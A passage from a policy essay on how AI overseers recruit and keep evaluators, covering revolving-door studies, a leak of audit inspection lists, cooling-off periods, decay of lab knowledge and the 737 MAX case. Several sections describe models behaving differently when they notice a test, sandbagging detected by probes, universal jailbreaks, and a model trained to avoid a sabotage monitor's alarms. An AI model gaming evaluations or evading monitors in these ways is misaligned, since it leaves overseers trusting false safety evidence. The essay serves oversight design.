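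There was little evidence of lower fines in the two years before or after a hire, though the count covers only public penalties and much bank supervision is confidential. If the bank result carried over to AI, a lab might become safer by hiring an evaluator from its overseer, and the public would regain part of what the overseer had lost.

### Patent examiners

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Applications are assigned more or less at random within a technical field, so an examiner cannot easily choose the good applications from a favoured firm. The researchers could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms,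 which was not possible in the bank and SEC studies.

Patent examiners who later left for a law firm granted it 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. They also favoured other firms they might have hoped to join. Their grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, and they favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no preference for firms near their universities. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners.

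Later patents also cited the patents that examiners granted to their future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards. The pay gap involved is small by AI standards. After two years, an examiner earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 (at 2024 rates), while a new patent attorney could make up to $160,000.

### Which of these an AI overseer would resemble

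The patent and SEC studies may both be right. A law firm that files patents benefits directly when an examiner is generous to it. But a firm that defends companies against the SEC loses little when an SEC lawyer is tough on another firm's client, and it may want to hire that lawyer. Patent examiners also decide largely alone, because the supervisors who must approve their work are usually too busy to check it properly, whereas SEC cases involve judges, opposing lawyers and sometimes the press.

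CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarises a legal article arguing that the revolving door covers more than one practice. Newer research by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang supports the more favourable view that officials who expect to leave first try to build their competence and reputation.

An evaluator could well go on to work for the company she is testing, as at the patent office. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so nearly every model she tests belongs to a potential employer, which gives her a motive to be lenient. But labs also employ people to attack their own models, so finding a serious flaw can help her get hired. I expect the two motives to affect different parts of her work. She has every reason to do impressive work where the lab can see the result, but might be lenient where nobody would notice, for example by trying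 ten ways to draw out a dangerous ability when she could have tried fifty.

That kind of leniency is fairly easy to check, because a second tester can rerun an evaluation. An overseer could have different staff repeat a random sample of tests, keep the records, and later compare the work of people who left for labs with that of people who stayed. But in a team of 100, it would take years for enough people to leave to give a firm answer.

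### The KPMG leak

Staff moves between the PCAOB and large audit firms closely parallel moves between an AI overseer and the labs. Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera (2022) studied whether such moves help to predict later inspection reports and audit quality. A firm that hires a former inspector could get a cleaner report by doing better audits or by learning where inspectors look, so it matters whether audit quality improves too.

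KPMG took the second route illegally. It had been doing badly in inspections, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information with him, including which KPMG audits the PCAOB was going to inspect. Over the next two years, a PCAOB official who hoped for a job at KPMG sent the firm further lists through another former colleague who had moved there. KPMG staff used the lists to review the chosen audits and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating in its internal training exams.

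The PCAOB's high pay may have meant fewer people were tempted, but it took only one insider to supply the later lists.

An overseer's test questions would be at least as useful to a lab as the lists were to KPMG. The lab could train a model to do badly on those tasks, or to refuse them, and the model would look safe without being any safer. The overseer would need to limit who can see the full set of tests and log each time someone opens it. When an employee leaves for a lab, it would need to replace the tests she knew. It could also choose some tests at the last minute, so that there would be no list of them to leak.

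### Who left government for AI companies in 2026

The best-known recruit of 2026 was Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. He told Axios that he would lead a new team at OpenAI working on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). CNBC also named Thomas Lind and Sihao Huang among the officials moving to AI companies. Lind was head of policy for the National Cyber Director, and his planned departure was one of several that were depriving the administration of technology advisers, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

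Anthropic has recruited from both parties. In February it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, 2026). The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, lists several former Biden officials at the company, including Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Financial News (2026) reports that Rishi Sunak, who created Britain's AI institute as prime minister, advises Anthropic, and that academics fear the companies are drawing policy talent away from government.

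These people worked on policy, and none of them had the job of deciding how dangerous a particular model was. The labs presumably wanted their knowledge of government and their contacts there. Their moves are a reason to worry about lobbying, but they are weak evidence about whether evaluators will leave or how evaluators behave before leaving. For evaluators, we would need the unpublished figures on how many leave each year, how long they stay and which employers they join.

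### What a waiting period costs

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a former official may not do certain kinds of work. US law makes some bank examiners wait a year before they take pay from a bank they supervised. The rule for senior SEC officials is looser. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for its clients for a year, but he could advise them behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out. Khuzami defended the revolving door by citing a study of SEC lawyers' careers by deHaan and colleagues, but the study did not cover senior leaders like him.

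A ban on appearing before the overseer would barely affect an engineer, who can help a lab pass a test without speaking to her old colleagues. A ban on working for the lab would be more effective, but it would also cost her much more. Suppose she could earn $700,000 a year at a lab, including shares, but $280,000 at a non-profit while she waits for the ban to end. The table shows what the wait would cost her for each year she had spent at the overseer.

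| Ban on joining a lab (illustration) | Income given up | Per year of service, after two years | Per year of service, after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $105,000 | $52,500 | $26,250 |
| Six months | $210,000 | $105,000 | $52,500 |
| One year | $420,000 | $210,000 | $105,000 |
| Two years | $840,000 | $420,000 | $210,000 |

Raising an employee's salary from the General Schedule ceiling of $197,200 to $400,000 would give her an extra $202,800 a year. If she planned to leave for a lab after two years, a one-year ban on joining one would cancel the whole gain. A long ban would therefore drive away the people the higher salary was meant to attract, while someone who never wanted to work for a lab would lose nothing.

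Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found the most leniency, also warn against assuming that bans are the answer. They point out that a ban could put talented people off joining the patent office, and that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder even if it biases them. Lucca and colleagues have a similar worry about bank regulators, who already struggle to keep their best-educated staff. But Sheila Bair, who ran the US deposit insurer during the financial crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. That might be bearable for a bank examiner, who has thousands of other banks to choose from, but it would bar an evaluator who had tested models from every frontier lab from ever working at one.

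Narrower bans are cheaper but less effective. US law already bars former officials for life from representing anyone before the government in a specific case they personally worked on. An evaluator who joined a lab would lose little under such a rule because she could work on the lab's next model, but her knowledge of the overseer's methods would be just as useful there. Officials must also stay out of matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating for a job. That rule is worth enforcing, but it may start too late, because patent examiners were lenient even to firms that never hired them.

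I would have most technical staff wait about three months on full pay before joining a lab. At a salary of $400,000, this would cost the overseer $100,000 for each person who left. In that time, the overseer could change its tests, and some of the models the person had seen could reach the market. A longer wait makes more sense for the few people who decide whether a lab may release a model, since their decisions are worth more to a future employer and harder for a colleague to redo.

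### Paying people to stay

Deferred pay puts the cost on the overseer instead of the recruit. Suppose the overseer pays an evaluator $300,000 a year and sets aside another $100,000 a year as a bonus, which she receives only if she stays three years. After two years, a lab offers her $700,000. If she left at once, she would earn $400,000 more over the next year but lose the $300,000 bonus, so the bonus would not keep her. She would earn more by waiting only if the bonus were due in less than nine months.

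Deferred pay on this scale can therefore delay a departure by some months, which is useful if an employee is halfway through testing a model, but it cannot match a lab's offer for long. If the whole bonus arrives on one day, several people hired together may leave the next week. Smaller payments every six months after the first year would avoid that, but would give staff less reason to stay at any one time. Recruits also have to believe that the overseer will pay. Someone who has seen the PCAOB's budget cut may value a promise of $300,000 in three years at much less, unless the money sits in a fund that a later minister cannot take back.

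## How quickly does knowledge of frontier AI go out of date?

Some of what a recruit learned at a frontier lab may lose much of its value within a year, but her ability to design a fair test could last her whole career. Nobody has measured how quickly either declines. The difference still matters to an overseer that pays bonuses to keep staff for a third year, because by then they may know little about how their old labs work, and the bonuses will not bring that knowledge up to date.

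### Four kinds of knowledge

An engineer who leaves a lab knows how it mixes its training data, which ideas failed and how to use the internal software that tracks a training run. Labs keep most of this secret, so she can't keep her knowledge current by reading, and she loses access to the software on her last day. The overseer can't easily ask someone else either, because relatively few researchers and engineers have the experience to train and improve frontier models (Fortune, 2026).

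She also knows how the newest models behave and fail. This changes with every major release, but anyone with good access can observe it from outside. If a new model tends to abandon long tasks unless the tester tells it to continue, a competent tester should notice within days. Tests also go out of date. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the group was tracking 13 more benchmarks, after adding nine the month before.

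Knowledge of how a lab makes decisions probably lasts longer. A former employee may still know a year or two after leaving who can delay a launch and how managers treat an awkward test result, but a company's priorities can change faster. By August 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and three of its engineers told Fortune (2026) that the company had failed to prioritise coding abilities. That is the view of a few unhappy employees, but if managers responded to such complaints, someone who had left a year earlier could easily misjudge what the lab was now rushing to build.

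Experimental design, statistics and security practice change slowly. For example, if a model solves 5 of 100 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%, and the calculation is the same for any model.

According to Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI*, no developer had defences in place to contain an AI system that might work against its users when Britain's AI Security Institute began to study the problem. The researchers had to simulate them, with one team defending and another attacking. By the time Irving wrote the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic had both deployed monitors for this purpose. The staff's knowledge of the labs' defences had gone out of date, but they could still use what they had learned about running such contests.

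The speeds in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Kind of knowledge | How fast it probably dates | How an overseer can refresh it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished training methods and internal tools | Months to a year | Only through recent work inside a lab |
| How current models behave and fail | With each major release | Testing the models |
| How labs make decisions | A year or two | Interviews, records and time inside a lab |
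| Experimental design, statistics and security practice | Many years | Reading and practice |

### What job adverts show

The best evidence on how technical skills age comes from ordinary employers. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared online job adverts from 2007 and 2019. It counted a skill as new if it appeared in at least 1,000 adverts in 2019 and was absent or about 20 times rarer in 2007. It counted a skill as obsolete if it was common in 2007 but had vanished or become five times rarer by 2019.

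In 2019 employers asked for at least one new skill in 47% of adverts for computer and mathematical jobs, compared with less than 20% in fields such as education and law. But only about 16% of the 2007 adverts for computer and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Employers seem to add new requirements much faster than they drop old ones. About 41% of computer and engineering adverts asked for a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with twelve years' experience.

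Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. In their model, a worker's earnings in year t are

w × [H + (t − 1)a] × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

where w is the wage rate in her field, H is what she learned at university, a is what she learns each year on the job and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. When Δ is high, each year's learning wears away sooner and experience is worth less. The earnings data fit this. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50.

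That decline is gradual, and people can replace skills that go out of date. Deming and Noray cite a study of programmers who used Adobe Flash, a tool for web animation. After Apple said it would stop supporting Flash, demand for Flash skills quickly collapsed, but the programmers' wages did not fall because they soon learned other skills.

More recent research finds AI skills spreading quickly. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of US job adverts asking for AI skills rose from under 1% before 2015 to almost 5% in 2025. New skills of all kinds that spread abroad typically appeared in British and Danish adverts two to four months after American ones. The consultancy PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* finds that skill requirements change twice as fast in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed.

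None of these studies can show how quickly a lab's secrets go out of date, because employers can advertise only for skills that have a public name. Most of the AI adverts in 2024 also asked for the ability to use AI tools, not just to build them. The adverts are reassuring, though, about the part of an overseer's expertise that dates slowly. They suggest that a good software engineer needs steady retraining but will still be useful after ten years.

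### A new leader every seven weeks

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for a third as long. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

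How often the leading model changes does not measure how quickly a person's knowledge goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later, on 23 April, and the newer model scored about three points higher on Epoch's index. Someone who knew how OpenAI trained the first would probably have known a good deal about how it trained the second.

A single change of method can matter more than several changes in which model leads the index. The best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI links this to the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A researcher who left a lab at the start of 2024 would have missed much of that shift, and her knowledge might have stayed mostly current for some months before much of it went out of date at once.

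### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the length of a stay affects what an overseer gets. Suppose the fast-dating part of a newcomer's knowledge is worth 100% on the day she leaves her lab and halves every h months. If she starts at once and stays for T months, its average value over her stay is

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT), where λ = ln 2 / h.

| Length of stay | Average if h = 6 months | If h = 12 months | If h = 24 months |
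|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 54% | 72% | 85% |
| 24 months | 34% | 54% | 72% |
| 36 months | 24% | 42% | 62% |
| 48 months | 18% | 34% | 54% |

A gap of c months between leaving the lab and joining the overseer multiplies every figure by e^(−λc). If h is 12, a six-month gap reduces each figure by 29%, so the average over a two-year stay falls from 54% to 38%. Irving, for example, left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the British institute in April 2024. At h = 12, about 21% of his fast-dating knowledge would have gone out of date in those four months. A slow hiring process has the same effect only if the recruit has already stopped working at her lab.

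The labs can also make departing staff wait. TechSpot reports that DeepMind's British contracts often bar people on projects such as Gemini from joining a competitor for six months, and may bar senior researchers for a year. Some spend that time on "garden leave", on full pay but not allowed to work elsewhere, which could also delay a move to an overseer. A year of garden leave would halve every figure in the table's middle column.

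### What h might be

Nobody has measured the half-life, h, of frontier AI knowledge. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) repeats a popular figure of about two and a half years, but that figure is for technical skills in general, not for people who train frontier models. If it did apply to them, an average of 77% of their knowledge would still be current over a two-year stay.

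Economists who need a depreciation rate tend to assume one. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) assumes that a firm's AI capability loses 15% of its value a year, then tries 20% and 30%. These rates imply half-lives from four years and three months (at 15%) down to just under two years (at 30%). The study's results hold at all three rates, so they give no reason to prefer one. A firm's capability may also last longer than any one employee's knowledge, because the firm can replace people who leave and retrain those who stay.

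People who have worked at DeepMind suggest that this knowledge goes out of date faster. One former contributor said that even six months away can significantly affect someone's ability to contribute to or lead AI development (HR Grapevine, 2025), and a former employee quoted in TechSpot called a year "forever in AI". Both remarks were complaints about being kept out of work, so they may be exaggerated.

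Google, however, would be unlikely to pay senior researchers to sit at home for a year if their knowledge lost its value in six weeks. But a long ban also discourages people from leaving, so its length is not a reliable measure of how long the secrets last. This evidence is compatible with a half-life of 6 to 24 months for training methods, but also with figures somewhat outside that range.

### Freshness against continuity

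The table assumes that a recruit is useful from her first day, which favours short stays. If she instead spends her first three months learning the job and contributes nothing, the average with h at 12 is 39% over a six-month stay, 49% over one year, 43% over two years and 28% over four. On these invented assumptions, a stay of about a year makes the best use of what she brought from the lab.

Short stays also deprive an overseer of institutional memory, which is what its staff remember about earlier work but never wrote down. Someone who was there for the last three launches knows why the team dropped a certain test, what the lab promised to fix and which of its excuses turned out to be true. A lab keeps its lawyers and engineers for years, so an overseer whose whole team changes every twelve months would have to take the lab's word for what the two sides had agreed. This knowledge grows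 over time, so a model that includes only the decay of knowledge understates the value of long service.

Staggering arrivals would ease the conflict. If four people each stay for two years and start six months apart, one of them will always have arrived within the last six months. At h = 12, her knowledge that dates quickly retains at least 71% of its initial value, while the average across the four is 54%. This works only if she shares what she knows, and her obligations to her old lab may prevent her from sharing some of it. She also knows only one lab, so an overseer of five labs would need recent arrivals from several of them. Secondments could supply a few such people, but there are limits on what seconded staff should do.

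If higher pay persuades a typical employee to stay for three years instead of two, the overseer has fewer vacancies and keeps more institutional memory. But at h = 12, the average value of her fast-dating knowledge over her stay falls from 54% to 42% of an up-to-date person's. Over two years she contributes as much of this knowledge as a permanently up-to-date person would in 13 months, and the third year adds only about two months more. The reason to pay a bonus for that year is her judgment and memory of past cases rather than her knowledge of how her old lab trains models.

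### Keeping staff up to date without replacing them

In Deming and Noray's formula, the industry sets Δ, the pace at which new tasks replace old ones, but an employer can influence a, the amount its staff learn each year. The same is true in the illustrative model. Suppose an employee regains the equivalent of 35% of her original fast-dating knowledge each year. At h = 12, her level then levels off near 50%, and her average over four years is 67%, compared with 34% without the learning. If h were 6, she would have to learn twice as much each year to level off at the same point.

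How much an overseer's permanent staff can learn depends largely on what the overseer has access to. Early access to unreleased models lets staff study new behaviour before the public sees it. With computing power, they can go beyond testing and practise training and modifying open-weight models, which anyone may download and examine. Since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Staff who work on them will not learn a lab's secret methods, but they will be handling systems only slightly less capable than the newest ones.

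The overseer needs the labs' current or recent engineers to learn about the methods themselves. A team that can question engineers about each new training run will learn what has changed since the last one, including changes that a former employee two years out of the lab would never think to ask about. Britain's institute cannot demand such conversations, and doubling its salaries would not change that. New recruits from the labs could tell it only what they remembered and were free to repeat.

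## Must an overseer match the labs' skills, or only be able to judge their work?

An overseer can do most of its work without anyone who could build a frontier model, as long as it has people who are very good at testing one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, even though the labs do not tell it how they trained the models. Outsiders find it harder to check how a lab trains its models or how much of its research AI now does, and a few people with recent lab experience could help a lot with this. Sometimes, though, a regulator lacks information more than skill. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding its flight-control software, partly because Boeing had not described it properly.

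Frontier-current expertise is the ability to build and train the newest AI systems as a lab's own researchers do. Evaluative competence is the ability to test a system and judge a developer's evidence about it without being able to build it.

### The case for judging

Finding a fault is often easier than making something without one. An engineer can spot a crack in a bridge she could not have designed, and a mathematician may need only a day to check a proof that took someone else a year. Regulators assess medicines, nuclear reactors and airliners without developing or building them.

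These regulators can also withhold a licence until the company produces convincing evidence. If an answer is unclear, the company has to try again, so the regulator needs less skill of its own. AISI can't withhold a licence, so when a lab gives it a vague report, it can ask for more but may have to find the answer by testing the model itself.

*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2002), distinguishes two kinds of expertise that help describe what a good judge knows. Contributory expertise is enough knowledge to contribute to a field. Interactional expertise is enough to have a worthwhile technical conversation with contributors and question them, without being able to do the work oneself.

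Collins gained his interactional expertise by spending years with physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, so the 4-kilometre instruments needed only their extra length to become sensitive enough. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a set-up the large instruments would need, and it had not. Barish agreed that the new set-up could bring new noise, though he thought this would be a matter of hard work and not a fundamental obstacle.

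A reviewer can ask a lab whether the model it tested had the same tools and safeguards as the one it plans to release. She can ask this without knowing how to train a model, but she needs to know that a difference could matter.

Useful expertise can also come from outside the obvious profession. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, in north-west England. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but in some respects they knew more than the government's scientists about how sheep and rainwater behaved on the hills. Collins and Evans count this as contributory expertise. The scientists needed enough interactional expertise in sheep farming to learn from the farmers. An AI overseer similarly needs staff who can learn from biologists, hackers and lab engineers, and many of the biologists and hackers have never worked at an AI lab.

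Interactional expertise has limits. Collins passed a test by answering questions as if he were a gravitational wave physicist, but only after nearly a decade in the field, and the organisers had banned mathematical questions. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and Collins and Evans call the attempt futile. He had also based his challenge to Barish on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist. An overseer's reviewers may likewise depend on lab staff willing to point out the weak points.

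Collins and Evans suspect that interactional expertise fades without regular contact with practitioners, though they say this needs testing. They also warn that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a science when they do not. An overseer who reads a lab's well-written account of why its model is safe faces this danger.

An AI evaluator may have both kinds of expertise. Someone whose job is to break safeguards is a contributory expert in attacking models, even if she can talk to the people who train them but couldn't train one herself. So whether an overseer must match the labs' skills depends on the task.

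### The case for matching the labs

Poor elicitation can be worse than no test, because ministers may rely on a result that understates the model's abilities. The people who trained the model know which tools it was trained to use and which instructions get the best results, while an outsider has to find out by trial and error.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a search through more than 2,700 records of the institute's past tests. The search found no case in which a model's written reasoning showed an intention to do badly, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. Someone who has trained such models could better judge whether the training could have rewarded this behaviour.

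The hardest problem is noticing what a lab has left out of its safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a lab argues that its model could not secretly sabotage the lab's code, because a monitoring system caught 99% of the attempts in a trial. A competent reviewer will check how many attempts there were and ask who designed them, but may not ask whether the lab had used the monitor's alarms to train the model. If it had, the model could have learned to avoid setting off alarms instead of not to sabotage code. The 99% figure would still be correct for the trial, but it would be much weaker evidence about the model's own behaviour. Someone who had recently run this sort of training would be much more likely to ask.

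### How much results depend on the tester

Recent measurements support the worry about elicitation, but much of the improvement in performance came from methods that do not require lab experience. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by AISI researchers, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. The models had much larger token budgets than usual. A token budget limits how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a model may read and write during one attempt. The models could also summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room, and submit more than one answer.

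| Set of tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
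| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on software tasks were small partly because the token budgets were already large. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million, performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25%. Models solved about 8% of AISI's own hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks.

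Testing with a fixed budget can also understate progress. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models scored higher with large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. An overseer that never changed its test set-up could therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

More generous testing can overstate ability too. For most tasks, the researchers counted a success if any of a model's answers was correct, and it could submit up to 999. In the trials where models got no feedback, success rates fell on most sets of tasks when only the first or last answer counted. Counting the best attempt makes more sense for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack has worked, than for medical advice, where a patient usually can't tell which of several answers is right.

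The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple, so an overseer could copy them if it had the computing budget and knew that it should. AISI's 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most 17.75 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that is about $89,000 for each model, compared with about $4,400 at a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The larger sum is less than half a year's salary for one engineer at the General Schedule ceiling. For this part of elicitation, an overseer with a small testing budget might gain more from extra computing power than from another recruit.

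Other improvements depend more on skill. For its hacking tests, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working on a task. Staff changed the model's instructions, its tools and the way it handled long tasks, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The better scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate, so good engineering can save an overseer money as well as reveal more of what a model can do.

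According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that elicitation affected results on some tasks much more than the model version did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR therefore treats its published measurements as reasonable lower bounds. The advantage of a good scaffold may be shrinking in some areas. On one set of software tasks, it raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, but AISI's later tests showed a smaller difference. AISI could not tell whether newer models need less help or the tasks had become too easy.

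There is less evidence on how much deeper access helps. AISI tested two ways to detect models that it had told to do badly on purpose. One used only what the models wrote, including their reasoning. The other used a "white-box" probe, a program trained to recognise signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's internal activity. With small models, the probe worked well at every level of difficulty, while the first method became less accurate as tasks got harder. With a larger model and a more complicated task, both became less accurate. Access to a model's internals can help, but these results do not show how much it would help with the newest models. Nobody seems to have measured how much better an evaluator does after seeing a lab's training records.

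### The British institute's record

AISI's work on safeguards is the best evidence that outsiders can test frontier models well. By the time of its trends report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The answers it obtained with these attacks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

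Getting past AI systems' safeguards is becoming harder in some areas. For one system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological weapons. A system released six months later took more than seven hours and a new kind of attack. If the time rose fortyfold again, one attack would take about seven weeks of full-time work. Attack times do not seem to have risen that much everywhere. The New York Times reported in 2026 that the institute had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But the two tests covered different kinds of misuse, and biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

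Other testers have failed to break some of the best-defended models. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood every attack FAR.AI ran. It found no universal jailbreak for either model for under an estimated $14,000. Two other leading models were much easier to break, and the estimated costs differed across models by more than a hundredfold. A better-funded or more skilful attacker might still have broken the two more resistant models, so the result does not contradict AISI's record.

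Misuse testing suits outsiders because success is easy to check. If a tester gets a model to produce forbidden instructions, she has shown that its safeguards failed, and she doesn't need to know how the lab trained it. If she finds nothing, the result is less conclusive, because a more skilled tester or one with more time might have succeeded. AISI's many successful attacks therefore show that it can find weaknesses, but not that it could certify a model as secure.

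The institute has also measured hacking ability quickly enough to be useful. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. One of AISI's tests has a model attempt a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

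That speed depended on Anthropic's permission, and the findings soon needed updating. Anthropic gave the institute two versions of Mythos, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. AISI reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded almost every time on the longest of its narrower hacking tasks, which would take a human expert up to 12 hours. These tests can therefore no longer measure the limit of the models' abilities. The institute mainly needs experienced hackers and test designers to build harder ones, and they need not have trained a frontier model.

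The record is less clear for risks that have not yet appeared. *Reflections on AISI* explains that the institute can concentrate on breaking defences where developers agree on the details of a threat and already have defences in place. People disagree much more about how an AI system might escape human control, so a tester of that risk also has to decide what to look for. Geoffrey Irving, its author, now thinks more highly of research outside the labs than he once did. His change of view supports hiring good independent researchers, but it does not show that they could inspect a training run from outside.

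### What the FAA was missing

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators focused on MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. According to DW, they suspected it had done so because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf, as is common in aviation. Experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities wrote the official international review, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that they concluded that delegation on this scale need not compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved. In this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work independently.

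The FAA's first problem was a lack of information. Boeing's technical description of MCAS did not fully explain when the software would activate or how strongly it could push the nose down, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. Boeing also changed the design during certification and communicated the changes poorly. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

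The FAA was short of skilled people too. The review found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the new design (Insurance Journal, 2019) and recommended that the FAA review the number of engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). More specialists might have noticed that the description was incomplete and asked for the rest.

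Whether the FAA had enough authority is harder to judge. It had the legal power to refuse approval, but the people with technical knowledge could not always use that power. The review found that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who were doing the FAA's work. A House committee also found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote that report, in harsher language than the international panel used. But the FAA had commissioned the panel, so the panel's finding that the agency did not understand MCAS is hard to dismiss as politics.

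More people who could design an airliner would not necessarily have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had plenty of them, and the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists its engineers' faulty technical assumptions among the causes. One concerned pilots unfamiliar with MCAS, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). A regulator would have had a much better chance of catching the danger if it had a full description of MCAS, enough flight-control specialists to study it and managers who listened to them.

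An AI overseer could easily face the same problem of incomplete information. A lab may keep training a model after the overseer has begun testing it, then release a version with new abilities. Former lab researchers on the overseer's staff would know this happens, but could not tell how much the model had changed unless the lab reported the changes or let them test it again. Requiring labs to report any important change during testing would help even an overseer that pays ordinary salaries.

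### Which tasks need frontier-current people

The table lists the skill and access each of the overseer's main tasks needs. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, not a measurement.

| Task | Main skills | Access needed | Need for frontier-current people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | Attacking safeguards, and knowledge of hacking, biology or chemistry | The model with the safeguards it will have on release | Low |
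| Capability measurement | Test design, scaffolding and statistics | A version without safeguards, a large token budget and time before release | One adviser per model |
| Review of safety cases | Questioning engineers, statistics and security | Full test results, a record of changes to the model and interviews with staff | One on each review |
| Inspection of training runs | Recent experience of training large models | Data, code, training logs and internal tools | Most of the inspection team |
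| Judging claims about automated AI research | Recent research experience and experimental design | Records showing what people and AI systems each did | About half of the team |
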